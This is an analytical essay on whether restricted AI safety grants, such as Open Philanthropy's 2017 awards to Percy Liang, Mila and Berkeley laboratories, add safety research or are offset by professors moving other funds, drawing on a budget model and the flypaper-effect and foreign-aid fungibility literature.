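# Do restricted AI safety grants change what well-funded machine learning professors work on?

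## The grants, the laboratories and the question

Since 2015 a small group of donors worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence has paid established machine learning professors to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, intended or not. The professors must spend the money on safety research. Most of them already had government grants, many also had company funding, and a few ran some of the most sought-after laboratories in the field, so it is hard to say how much safety research the grants added.

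A typical award shows why it is hard to tell whether these grants change what professors work on. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,337,600 to Stanford University for work by Percy Liang, a professor of computer science, and three graduate students. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the grant ran from July 2017 to July 2021 at $320,000 to $350,000 a year, and Liang planned to spend about 20 per cent of his research time on the agenda it supported. His initial topics included robustness against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a system) and getting a system to recognise when it does not know the answer. Both are safety topics, but many machine learning researchers were also studying them in 2017 without safety funding.

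The grant's effect depends on what Liang's laboratory would have done without it. If the three students would have worked on something unrelated, the donor paid for three students' worth of safety research and part of a professor's time. If they would have written the same papers on government or company money, the grant added nothing to their safety research, and the donor in effect paid for whatever the laboratory did with the money this freed.

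A *restricted grant*, or earmark, is money that a donor gives on condition that the recipient spends it on a named purpose, here AI safety research. *Fungibility* is the degree to which the recipient can offset that restriction by moving its other money, so that the grant acts like unrestricted income. *Additional research* is safety research that would not have happened without the grant.

A hypothetical professor has three students, one working on robustness and two on image recognition, all funded by a gift from a technology company. A donor offers her a grant to fund one student, for safety work only. She could hire a fourth student to work on safety, which would be additional research. Or she could move the robustness student onto the grant and use the freed company money to hire a fourth student for image recognition. This is *displacement*: the grant pays for work that other funds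 would have covered, which frees those funds for something else. Or she could move one of the image recognition students onto the grant, describe his unchanged project as "reliable perception", and use the freed money to hire another student for image recognition. This is *relabelling*: describing existing or planned work as safety research without changing it. In all three cases, the laboratory ends up with four students, its accounts balance, and the donor gets a report on a safety project.

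### What a laboratory costs

The principal investigator, the professor who leads a university machine learning laboratory and is responsible for its grants, usually draws a salary from the university for the nine months of the US teaching year. She has to raise money for nearly everything else: stipends and tuition for doctoral students, salaries for postdocs (recent PhDs on short contracts), her own summer pay, and computing. The university adds a percentage to these costs, called overhead or indirect costs, to help pay for buildings and administration. Canadian laboratories have much the same costs, but federal research grants there do not normally pay the professor.

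The doctoral student is a natural unit for measuring grants. UNC Computer Science's *Student Compensation* (2023) lists the cost of one research assistant at the University of North Carolina for twelve months of 2023–24 as $42,931 in pay, $11,080 in tuition, $5,883 in health cover and other benefits, and $5,985 in fees, most of them for the department's computer services. The total is $65,879 before overhead, which the university charges on everything except tuition and fees. An illustrative overhead rate of 50 per cent would add about $24,000, bringing the total to roughly $90,000 a year.

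Nine years earlier, a theorist at Rutgers University had reached the same figure. In *Line-item cost of one student-year on a grant?* (2014), he put the cost of a student at around $90,000 a year with overhead, and complained that a small award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), then capped at $500,000, could hardly support more than one. The two figures are closer than nine years of inflation would suggest. Tuition may be part of the reason, because universities differ greatly in how much of it they charge to a professor's grant. In Emory University's *PhD Funding Rates for Faculty Sponsors by Academic Year*, the list price for 2025–26 is $73,200, of which the professor's grant pays $11,554.

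Georgia Tech's *Planning Proposal Budgets*, guidance for its College of Sciences, tells professors to request a stipend of $37,500 per student in 2026–27, rising to $45,500 by 2031–32. A student's full cost on a US grant that starts now therefore seems likely to be nearer $100,000 a year.

Liang's grant was substantial even for a Stanford professor. At $90,000 a student, it would pay for a little under four students a year, enough for the planned three and some other costs. It was also more than two and a half times the ceiling on a small NSF award, as the Rutgers researcher understood it.

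### Gifts, sponsored projects and what the accountants check

Outside money reaches a laboratory in one of two legal forms. The first is the sponsored project award, the usual form for government grants. University of Utah's *Funding Determination* says such an agreement typically includes a line-item budget tied to the project plan, limits on spending within each category, a duty to ask before making certain purchases, regular financial reports and a right of audit. The sponsor may also reserve the right to ask for its money back if the scope of the work changes without approval. Harvard University's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards* adds that the agreement binds the university to carry out specific research plans, and that a sponsor can demand repayment if the university does not.

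A gift comes with fewer conditions than a sponsored project. According to University at Buffalo's *Distinguishing between gifts and sponsored activities*, a gift carries no indirect costs or specific deliverables, the donor does not approve expenditures in advance, and the university only has to provide a general statement afterwards of how it used the money. Columbia University's *Distinguishing Gifts from Sponsored Projects* does not let donors retain control over a gift, but allows a short proposal, a general budget and progress reports. A donor can still restrict a gift to a purpose, but Harvard University describes accountability for gifts as "more moral than legal" and says that a donor will find it very difficult to get money back unless deliberate misuse is proven.

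One reason a donor might choose the weaker form, a gift, is that it costs less. On the North Carolina figures, a student who costs $90,000 on a sponsored award costs about $66,000 on a gift that bears no overhead, so the same sum supports over a third more students. In exchange, the donor gives up most of its power to enforce the restriction.

Neither form tests whether the grant produced research that would not have happened otherwise, though. An auditor can confirm that the student whose stipend the grant paid was working on the project and that the budget allowed for the hardware, but not whether the student would have chosen the same thesis anyway. The clause on scope of work comes closest to a check on content, but it only compares the research with the plan the professor submitted, so a professor who submits work she had already decided to do will pass most easily.

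The two forms do affect how freely a professor can rearrange the rest of her budget. *Movable money* means laboratory funds whose use she can change, such as gifts, as opposed to awards tied to a stated project. A new restricted grant can displace little in a laboratory funded entirely by sponsored projects, because the old money has to stay with those projects. If company gifts fund the laboratory, the professor can quickly make the swap described above.

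### The donors and their grants

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the first of these grants in 2015 through a competition for AI safety research, paid for mostly by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, followed in 2016 and became the main source of multi-year awards to individual professors.

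Three of those awards, including Liang's, date from 2017. The second was $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), split between Yoshua Bengio's group at the Université de Montréal and two professors at McGill University, according to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes the third, two gifts for a project under the roboticists Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who were each to spend about 20 per cent of their time on it, alongside four graduate students. Some later money went to the same places. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records a further gift to Dragan's laboratory in 2025, and Open Philanthropy made a separate two-year grant to Mila. It also paid for students at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt, who fits the description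 "established" least because he was an assistant professor at the time.

| Recipient | Sum (US$) | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | 1,337,600 | July 2017 to July 2021 | 334,000 |
| Yoshua Bengio and co-investigators, Université de Montréal | 1,600,000 | four years, awarded July 2017 | 400,000 |
| Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, McGill | 800,000 | four years, awarded July 2017 | 200,000 |
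| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | 1,450,016 | four years, awarded October 2017 | 363,000 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley | 1,111,000 | three years | 370,000 |
| Mila, as an institute | 2,000,000 | two years | 1,000,000 |
| Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab, UC Berkeley | 775,000 | awarded February 2025 | n/a |

The 2017 awards total about $5.2 million over four years, or $1.3 million a year. At $90,000 per student per year, that would support about fourteen doctoral students at a time, perhaps a few more because a student in Montreal costs less than one in California. The most the grants could have added directly is therefore about fourteen students' research, and only if all the money had gone to hiring people for work that would not otherwise have existed. Any further effect would have to come indirectly, such as through the professors' own attention or what the students did afterwards.

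Both Berkeley awards to Dragan, the joint one with Levine and the later one for her laboratory, were gifts, which give the funder the least legal control over the recipient. Gifts are therefore not rare among these grants.

### How well funded were they?

Displacement is a concern only if the professors had other money to move. There is strong evidence that those in Montreal did. University Affairs reported that in September 2016 the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a federal programme, gave C$93.6 million to the Université de Montréal and two partner schools for research on deep learning. Quebec set aside C$100 million for the city's AI community. In spring 2017 the federal government added C$125 million over five years for a national AI strategy, which it divided among three institutes, including Mila, according to University Affairs. Open Philanthropy's grant arrived in July 2017.

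Companies also gave money, in smaller amounts. Google gave US$4.5 million in 2016 and another C$3.9 million over three years from 2020, according to Goodmans' *Google Canada Invests CA$ 3.9 Million in Montréal-Based AI Institute, Mila*.

Research Money's *Quebec AI institute Mila opens giant new facility in Montreal* puts Quebec's direct support for Mila at C$80 million over five years, or C$16 million a year. Open Philanthropy was paying US$600,000 a year, about C$780,000 at the exchange rate of the time. That is roughly a twentieth of the contribution from Quebec, one of Mila's funders.

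A professor could not redirect all of that money, because an institute's budget covers more than its laboratories' research. Mila's public money came with a duty to carry out the province's AI strategy, and the institute had corporate laboratories, start-up space and a technology transfer centre to fill in its new building. Some of the public money did reach individual professors in a flexible form. The national strategy created the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which give their holders dedicated research funding for "fundamental and applied AI topics", according to Mila's *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. That purpose is so broad that a chairholder could pay for a robustness student one year and a vision student the next without asking anybody. Open Philanthropy's own write-up describes the Montreal institute as "already fairly well-funded".

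There is no comparable set of budgets for the American recipients, but *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) counted how many professors had received company funding. It searched the public CVs and websites of tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from any of fourteen large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding it could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received at least one. Among those working on AI, 48 of 83 (58 per cent) had. Including company fellowships during graduate study and past employment raises the figure for all computer science professors to 84 per cent.

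Liang, Levine, Dragan and Steinhardt worked at Stanford and Berkeley, so the sample is very close to the group in question. But Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding of 118 further professors, and if none of those had company money, the 52 per cent would fall to 29. They also asked whether a professor had *ever* received such money, but not how much, so a $10,000 award a decade ago counts the same as a gift that supports half a laboratory today.

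Published papers suggest that company funding is widespread but supports only a small share of papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, collected the funders named in the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers naming a company rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit funders supported about 51 per cent of papers, while 39 per cent of all papers and 53 per cent of those at the machine learning conferences named no funder.

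Someone still paid for the papers that name no funder. The gap probably reflects general laboratory money, university support, company researchers publishing on salary, and authors who forgot to acknowledge their funding. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their funding data as a lower bound. A large minority of papers in the field name no funder, which makes it hard to trace a safety grant through the papers it supported.

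The premise holds up reasonably well, since the professors in the table worked where outside money was common and, in Montreal's case, abundant. Displacement depends most on how much of each professor's own budget could be redirected in the year the grant arrived, and that figure is missing.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 grants came during a period of growth. Government funding has since become scarcer and less certain, so a US professor who receives a similar grant today is in a different position.

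Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that the NSF, a leading federal funder of university research, had made 6,200 awards in the fiscal year by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The agency had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion. According to a *Nature* analysis reported by Wen (2026) in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, the total number of awards for the year is expected to be 46 per cent below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the lowest in more than four decades.

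Two changes in how the NSF handles its money caused much of this. The agency used to pay many grants in yearly instalments, but it now mostly pays the full amount at the start, so the same budget covers fewer new projects. It has also moved $1 billion of its $8.8 billion into a central account that the ordinary grant programmes cannot use. According to an employee whom Wen cites, most of that is for a programme on advanced materials and artificial intelligence. Some AI professors may therefore regain funding they lost, though for work on subjects the government picks. Galileo's *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base* (2026) reports a White House proposal, planned to take effect on 1 October 2026, under which political appointees would vet research grants for whether they advance the president's priorities.

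In 2025 the administration also froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard, and Columbia agreed to pay $200 million to recover $400 million in research funding. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* recounts these disputes and notes that judges later restored hundreds of grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, and that Harvard won its case, but that many universities froze hiring in the meantime. Congress did keep federal overhead rates, which affect the cost of funding a student, at the levels universities had already negotiated when it passed the spending law of February 2026, according to The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026).

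The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* shows that computer science departments had fewer tenure-track professors at every rank in 2025 than in 2024, with assistant professors down 6.6 per cent and full professors down 5.4 per cent. The departments still plan to hire, and even after the decline they have about a fifth more assistant professors than in 2020.

The other pressure is access to computing. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes a "compute divide" in which academics struggle to get the machines they need to develop competitive models, although some teams reproduce industrial results with far less. Companies partly fill the gap with in-kind support. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes AI in science, discloses research credits from OpenAI. Such credits cannot pay a stipend, but they can free up cash that a laboratory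 would have spent on computing, so they are indirectly fungible.

New money for safety research has appeared alongside the cuts, from companies as well as governments. The Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025) announced a fellowship with Microsoft for research on trustworthy AI in the same issue that reported how federal uncertainty was affecting faculty hiring. The British government's AI Security Institute opened an international fund for alignment research in 2025. Such arrangements have some precedent, since Abdalla and Abdalla mention that Amazon and the NSF had earlier jointly put up $20 million for a programme on fairness in AI. But a professor who wants to work on safety now has more places to apply for funding, which weakens any one donor's claim that the work depended on its grant.

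Scarce funding, by contrast, makes displacement harder. A professor who has just lost a federal award will probably spend her gifts on keeping the students it supported, which leaves less money to move around when a restricted grant comes in. A safety grant in 2026 may be the reason a student has a place at all, which was much less likely in Montreal in 2017. But scarcity also gives the professor a stronger motive to relabel whatever she is already doing as safety research, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

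## When a restriction binds: the budget theory

Economists have a simple theory of what restricted grants do, which they developed mostly to study grants to governments. In this theory, a restriction matters only if the recipient would have spent the same money differently without it. A safety restriction therefore has no effect on a professor who would have spent the money on safety anyway.

Take a laboratory that receives *B* dollars a year from everyone except the safety donor. Left to herself, its professor would spend a share *a* of any budget, large or small, on work that counts as safety. She may also hold awards that oblige her to do some safety work, such as a federal grant for a robustness project, and *F* is the yearly value of those. Without the donor, she spends on safety either what she would choose, *aB*, or what she has already committed, *F*, whichever is larger:

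safety spending without the grant = max(*aB*, *F*)

The donor then adds a restricted grant of *G* dollars a year. Her budget is now *B* + *G*, so she would choose to spend *a*(*B* + *G*) on safety. Her commitments have grown too, to *F* + *G*. Again the larger figure wins:

safety spending with the grant = max(*a*(*B* + *G*), *F* + *G*)

The additional research is the second line minus the first. The restriction *binds* when *F* + *G* is larger than *a*(*B* + *G*), because the professor then has to spend more on safety than she would like.

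It may be easier to think of the restriction as a cap on what she can spend on other subjects. Neither the donor's money nor *F* can go to them, so the cap is *B* − *F*. If she never wanted to spend more than that on them, she can accept the donor's terms and spend as she would if the money were unrestricted.

### Three invented laboratories

The only real figure in the table below is the grant of $334,400, the yearly average of the 2017 award to Percy Liang's group at Stanford. The values of *B*, *a* and *F* are invented and do not describe any real laboratory, including Liang's. Each hypothetical laboratory has $2.0 million a year from other sources.

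| Share spent on safety by choice (*a*) | Safety awards that cannot move (*F*) | Safety spending without the grant | Safety spending with the grant | Additional | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $0 | $300,000 | $350,160 | $50,160 | $284,240 |
| 5% | $0 | $100,000 | $334,400 | $234,400 | $100,000 |
| 15% | $200,000 | $300,000 | $534,400 | $234,400 | $100,000 |

The professor in the top row wants to spend 15 per cent of her new, larger budget on safety, which is $350,160. The grant covers nearly all of that. She adds $15,760 from her other funds and moves the remaining $284,240 she used to spend on safety to other work. At about $90,000 a student, the donor has paid for roughly half a student's worth of extra safety research and three students' worth of the laboratory's other work. The restriction does not bind, so an unrestricted gift of the same size would have had the same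 effect.

A professor with a 5 per cent share, by contrast, would like to spend only $116,720 on safety after the grant arrives, but she has to spend $334,400. She can move to other work only the $100,000 of her own money that she was already spending on safety. Her safety spending therefore rises by $234,400, about 70 per cent of the grant.

The professors in the top and bottom rows are equally well funded and equally interested in safety. But $200,000 of the safety work in the bottom row is funded by awards that can't be moved to other work, so that professor can withdraw only $100,000 and the donor again gets about 70 per cent. The donor's return differs almost fivefold between the two laboratories because of the terms of other funders' awards.

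When the restriction binds, the professor can shift to other work only the movable money she was already spending on safety, which is *aB* − *F*. Spending on safety research therefore rises by the grant minus that amount. If she was spending no movable money on safety, it rises by the whole grant.

Grant size therefore matters more than one might expect. Suppose the donor gave the laboratory in the top row $1 million a year. Its professor could still withdraw only her original $300,000, so $700,000 would be additional. Roughly tripling the grant raises the extra research about fourteenfold. A donor who spreads its money in modest grants across many laboratories that already do some safety work may get very little for it, while one big grant to a laboratory with no such history is hard to offset. (Whether one professor could supervise $1 million of new safety work is another matter.)

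With $2.0 million in other money, no fixed safety awards and the Stanford-sized grant, the additional research falls as the share *a* rises from zero, reaches a low of about $48,000 at 14.3 per cent, and then rises. A professor who spends 60 per cent of her money on safety would add about $200,000. The restriction doesn't change her spending; the donor gains because it chose someone who puts most of any new money into safety. The grant therefore adds least when a professor has enough safety work to displace but not enough interest to expand it much. An established machine learning professor with a line of robustness papers could easily fit that description.

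### A broad definition of safety

These results depend on what the donor counts as safety work. Suppose the professor with the 5 per cent share also spends 10 per cent of her budget on robustness and on getting systems to report their own uncertainty. If the donor counts only the original, narrow 5 per cent, the grant increases that work by $234,400. If the donor also counts the robustness and uncertainty work, her safety share is 15 per cent and the restriction no longer binds. She then expands everything in proportion, and the narrow work grows by $16,720, or 5 per cent of the grant.

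Donors may still have good reasons to define the subject broadly. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most promising, and it decided to keep his possible directions "relatively open". Its programme officer had previously doubted one line of Liang's research and then changed his mind. Deferring to the expert is sensible if the donor is unsure what will work. But a broader subject weakens the restriction, because more of the laboratory's existing work qualifies.

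If the professor relabels her image recognition work to pass it off as safety, *a* goes up from the donor's point of view, but her research doesn't change. The result in the model is the same whether the donor knowingly chose a loose definition or the professor talked the donor into one.

New students do not show how much the grant adds to safety work either. Each of the three laboratories can take on nearly four more students with the grant. Safety work grows by the equivalent of two or three students in the laboratory with the 5 per cent share, but by only about half a student in the top-row laboratory. To tell these two cases apart, a donor would have to look at what the students it did not pay for are working on.

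### When other money is tied to other subjects

The formula assumes that a professor without the grant could spend as much on safety as she wanted, but often she could not. Suppose that $1.9 million of the top-row laboratory's $2.0 million comes from awards for computer vision. Its professor would like to spend $300,000 on safety but has only $100,000 available for it. The Stanford-sized grant lets her spend the $350,160 she would choose with the larger budget, so about $250,000 of the grant is additional safety spending, five times the formula's estimate.

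The effect of a restricted safety grant on a well-funded laboratory depends on how freely the laboratory can spend its existing money. A laboratory funded by government awards for other subjects may have a large income but almost nothing to spend on a new interest, while one with the same income from company gifts could have taken up that interest at any time. The grant therefore changes the first laboratory's work much more, provided the professor wants to work on safety.

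But tied money is tied only until the award ends, after a few years, and the professor decides what to propose next. If the safety donor is already covering her robustness students, she may write her next federal proposal about something else. So a grant that looks well protected against displacement in its first year could be much less protected by its fourth.

### What the donor buys with fungible money

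When the restriction doesn't bind, the donor is paying for the laboratory's *marginal* project, the one it would have dropped with slightly less money. *How do we know we get what we pay for?*, a World Bank blog post about development aid, compares this to finding $100 in the street before doing the weekly shopping. The shopper would have bought the groceries anyway, but the $100 might have bought some extra chocolate.

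The model assumes that the marginal dollar is spent like the average one, with 15 per cent going to safety. In a real laboratory, all of it might go to one thing. If the professor always protects her safety students and spends any surplus on computing for large vision models, a fungible safety grant pays for more of that computing. But if a safety student is the first person she would drop when money is short, the grant pays to keep him. The donor could not tell which case applies from the laboratory's average spending.

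This matters to a donor worried about advanced AI because the marginal project could be work that makes systems more powerful, which the donor might not want to fund at all. Aid donors have similarly feared for decades that money for schools would end up paying for soldiers. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) examined the budgets of 14 developing countries and found no evidence of this, but found that governments moved money between civilian purposes.

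### The flypaper effect

Economists have tested the budget theory with mixed results, starting with grants from central governments to local ones. A town could pass a grant on to its residents by cutting taxes, or take a share of a rise in their income by raising taxes. Under the theory, a dollar of grant money and a dollar of residents' income should therefore have about the same effect on the town's spending.

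Local governments spend more out of a grant than out of an equal rise in residents' income. Inman (2008), in his review *The Flypaper Effect*, recounts that James Henderson and Edward Gramlich found in the late 1960s that a dollar of extra income raised local public spending by 2 to 5 cents, while a dollar of grant money raised it by 30 cents and often by as much as a full dollar. Gramlich's colleague Arthur Okun observed that "money seems to stick where it hits", and the finding became known as the *flypaper effect*. In an earlier article with the same title, Hines and Thaler (1995) wrote that theory predicts a dollar of grant money should raise spending by 5 to 10 cents in most US states, but they noted estimates near a dollar.

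Politicians apparently expected all along that grants would raise public spending. After paying off its debt in 1835, the US federal government decided to share its surplus among the states. Hines and Thaler quote Henry Clay assuring the Senate that the states would spend the money on public improvements, though under simple theory they had little reason to.

Some of the apparent stickiness comes from how governments hand out grants. Brian Knight, whose work Inman describes, studied federal highway money in the United States. Politicians bargained hardest for it when their states most wanted roads, and those states would have spent more on roads anyway. In a simple comparison, each dollar of grant appeared to add a full dollar of road spending. Once Knight allowed for the bargaining, he could reject that figure, but he could not rule out a smaller flypaper effect. Safety donors choose recipients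 who show an interest in safety, so crediting all of a funded professor's safety papers to the grant would be the same error.

Several studies get round the problem by using grants that changed for reasons unrelated to what the recipient wanted. Inman lists four, and their results are far apart:

| Study | Source of the extra money | Extra spending per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ladd | US states' windfall from the 1986 tax reform | $0.40 |
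| Singhal | US states' settlement with tobacco companies | $0.20, on tobacco control alone |
| Dahlberg and colleagues | Swedish grants to towns losing population | $1.00 |
| Gordon | US school aid that shifted with new census figures | $1.00 in the first year, almost nothing after three |

Most of this evidence concerns a choice that a laboratory does not face, between spending public money and returning it to taxpayers. Singhal's result is more relevant because it concerns how a government divides its budget. Extra income in general had almost no effect on tobacco control spending, yet 20 cents of each settlement dollar went there. The source of the money seems to have influenced how governments spent it. Gordon found that school districts took time to adjust their own budgets, but then offset the grants almost completely. A donor who judges a four-year grant by its first year could therefore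 overestimate its effect.

### Foreign aid

Aid to governments is more similar to a safety grant. A donor gives money for a named purpose to a government that already spends on that purpose and others, and researchers check whether the government moved its own money away from that purpose.

*Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Pack and Pack, 1990) found that Indonesia largely spent aid as the donors intended and did not reduce its own tax effort. *Foreign Aid and the Question of Fungibility* (Pack and Pack, 1993) found that the Dominican Republic's government shifted enough money between categories to thwart the donors. Both papers are econometric studies of a single country by the same two economists, so the difference in results probably comes more from the countries than from the researchers.

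Feyzioglu and colleagues looked for a more general answer in data from 1971 to 1990. In a sample of 38 countries, they estimated that a dollar of aid raised total government spending by 33 cents, with the rest going to tax relief. In a smaller sample of 14 countries with better data, the estimate was 95 cents.

They then took the 14 countries and looked at cheap loans that lenders had earmarked for particular sectors. Their measure of fungibility compares what an earmarked dollar does to a sector's budget with what an ordinary dollar of government money does. If the earmarked dollar adds a full dollar, fungibility is 0. If it adds no more than the ordinary dollar would, fungibility is 1. In transport and communication, an ordinary dollar added 10 cents and a loan dollar added 92, so that

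fungibility = (1 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.09

which is close to no fungibility at all. Loans for energy came out at 0.65 and loans for agriculture at 1.08, or complete fungibility within the margin of error. On the same scale, the grant to the invented laboratory with a 5 per cent share would score about 0.3, and the grant to the one in the top row would score 1.

These numbers are somewhat uncertain because there were only 128 yearly observations, and the researchers had sector-by-sector data for loans but not for grants. When they estimated all the sectors together, the transport result held, but health loans got a fungibility of −3.96, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1.

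Feyzioglu and colleagues do not know why money given for transport was spent on transport, but they suggest two reasons. Lenders often required the government to put up a matching sum, and roads and ports are hard to divide, so a government that planned to pay for a third of a port can't easily withdraw its third. Both reasons have some counterpart in a laboratory. A professor can't sensibly fund 60% of a doctoral student for a year and then stop. When a donor asks for a share of the professor's own time, that is something like requiring a matching contribution.

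The most detailed evidence comes from Vietnam, where the World Bank paid to rehabilitate 5,000 kilometres of rural road (World Bank, *Funding what the donor intended*). *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid* (Van de Walle and Mu, 2007) used a survey of the areas involved and found that local governments had repaired fewer kilometres than the project intended but had built more new road. The money mostly stayed in roads, but some of it went to the road work that local governments preferred.

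Safety grants seem quite likely to work similarly. A professor who takes money for a donor's favourite problem may spend it on a related problem that she finds more tractable, and both will pass as safety research. This would satisfy a donor who only wanted some safety research, but not one who wanted particular questions answered.

Estimates of how much the Vietnamese road aid displaced local funds depend on how areas are compared. *Do donors get what they paid for?*, another analysis of World Bank road aid there, first compared the change in areas that had the project with the change in areas that did not, and found that the project had added almost nothing. After better allowance for how the World Bank had picked the areas, the estimate of displacement fell to about a third of the aid. This correction went in the opposite direction from Knight's, so we can't safely assume which way the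 choice of recipients will bias an estimate.

If a third of the Stanford-sized grant were diverted, as in the Vietnamese road-building case, about $223,000 a year would be additional. The budget theory predicts $50,000 for the laboratory in the top row, and a perfect flypaper effect would make all $334,400 additional. The Vietnamese figure is not a reliable estimate for a computer science department, but the gap between these amounts is a fair measure of how much depends on the recipient's behaviour.

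Vietnam's health ministry offset aid in a way that is harder to detect. When a donor targeted certain provinces, the ministry announced from the start that it would give more of its own money to the others, according to a study by Adam Wagstaff described in the World Bank's post on fungibility. The aid stayed within health, but the other provinces benefited too. A university department could similarly give its next internal fellowship to a colleague of a professor who has just won a safety grant. Comparing the two professors would then be misleading, because the grant would have changed both of their budgets.

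The form of the aid also seems to matter. *The Impact of Aid on Total Government Expenditures* (Marc, 2015) found that aid passing through the government's budget was partly fungible, while aid that bypassed it was not. Marc used technical cooperation, typically experts and training that the donor provides directly, as a proxy for aid that bypassed the budget. A safety donor could similarly give a fellowship directly to a student, who could take it to whichever laboratory suited the project. The professor could still spend less of her own money on safety in response, but the fellowship would give her no new money to reallocate.

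In *Aid and Government Fiscal Behavior*, a review of the previous ten years of research, Morrissey (2015) concluded that people had overstated how fungible aid is, and that fungible aid did not seem to be less effective. The second finding may not reassure a safety donor much. A poor country's government and its donors both want better health and roads, so health aid that ends up funding roads still does some good in the donors' view. It is less clear that a donor worried about AI would see any good in a safety grant that ends up funding an image recognition project.

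### Why a professor may not behave like a government

Inman thinks politics best explains the flypaper effect. Voters cannot fully control the officials who spend on their behalf, so officials tend to keep the grants they receive. In New York, large school districts raised spending by the full amount of each grant, while small districts treated grants much like residents' income. A laboratory is smaller than any school district, and one person makes most of its decisions. Vegh and Vuletin's *Unsticking the Flypaper Effect Using Distortionary Taxation* instead attributes the effect to the economic damage done by raising taxes, which makes a grant worth more to a government than the same income in residents' hands. Professors don't levy taxes, so if these were the only causes of the flypaper effect, we would expect the budget theory to work better for laboratories than for governments.

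Some evidence suggests that individuals produce flypaper effects too. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2009), in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, studied a US firm that added its own contributions to its employees' retirement savings. When the firm chose how to invest its contributions, employees ignored that choice in investing their own. After the rules changed and employees chose both at the same time, they treated the two as a single portfolio. A professor typically hears about her grants at different times of year, from different people, with different forms, so she may never work out how a safety grant could free money elsewhere. It would be rash to assume this of somebody who has run a laboratory for fifteen years, though, because managing several accounts so that every student gets paid is a large part of the job.

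Time may be a stronger constraint than money. In the model, the professor can turn a freed dollar into other research, but somebody has to supervise that research, and a grant doesn't add hours to her week. A promise of time, like Liang's 20 per cent, works differently from a promise about money because she has no new hours to offset it with. If she would otherwise have spent 5 per cent of her time on safety, keeping the promise takes 15 points away from other work. If she would have spent 25 per cent anyway, the promise changes nothing. Loose definitions weaken promises about time just as they weaken promises about money, and promises about time are even harder to check.

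Changing topic is also hard for the professor and her students, and how hard has to be estimated from studies of scientists who switched. This difficulty partly protects the donor, because a professor cannot quickly turn her existing safety work into something else. A student two years into a robustness thesis will probably finish it whoever pays his stipend. But she can put him on the grant without changing his thesis, and hire next year's student to work on vision. The difficulty of switching also makes relabelling more tempting, because it is the only way to satisfy a donor who funds a new field without anybody learning that field.

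A donor could in principle set a stronger condition, requiring the laboratory to maintain its existing safety spending and add the grant to it. The top-row laboratory would then do $634,400 of safety work a year instead of $350,160. Aid donors have considered this kind of condition, and Feyzioglu and colleagues explain why it seldom works. Last year's budget is a poor guide to what the recipient would have spent this year without the aid, since its income fluctuates. Several donors may be funding the same thing without coordinating, and some aid never appears in the budget at all. A laboratory has all of these problems on a smaller scale. Its $300,000 of safety work might be three students and some computing, and when one student graduates, that spending drops by nearly a third for reasons unrelated to any donor.

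The donor can still decline to renew the grant. Feyzioglu and colleagues leave this out of their model, and say that including it would require a theory of how the recipient weighs the penalty for being caught. A professor who wants another four years of funding has a reason to do more safety research than the agreement requires, particularly if she values the money more than the freedom to move it. But this helps only if the donor can distinguish the extra research from what she would have done anyway. The professor in the top row can show $334,400 worth of good safety research every year, done by students whom the grant paid. To object, the donor would need to know that $284,240 of it would have been done without the grant.

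## What the funders' own records show

Donors usually have limited knowledge of what happens in a laboratory, but Open Philanthropy published what it expected from its 2017 grants. In April 2017 it also reviewed a 2015 grant that had by then paid for a year and a half of research. Staff at the receiving institutions read most of these pages before publication, which makes blunt criticism of a professor unlikely, but Open Philanthropy was fairly open about its own doubts.

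### The 2015 competition

In the earlier grant, Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 towards the Future of Life Institute's research competition. Musk had given $6 million for the round, but nearly 300 teams applied, and Open Philanthropy concluded that the institute would have to turn away good proposals without more money. With the extra money, the institute chose 37 teams and planned to award them about $7 million, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

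In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it "fairly likely" that some of the winners would otherwise have found money elsewhere. It did not consider this a major concern, because it doubted that most of them would have and because it wanted the field's first formal competition to go well, so that talented applicants would not leave discouraged.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives two estimates of what the money changed, one of which concerns the projects the institute would have rejected without Open Philanthropy's contribution. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. In 2015, it thought the competition would have been very unlikely to fund those eight otherwise. By 2017 it was less sure, because the institute might have kept some of them by cutting other grants. Based on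 their first-year reports, it thought six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

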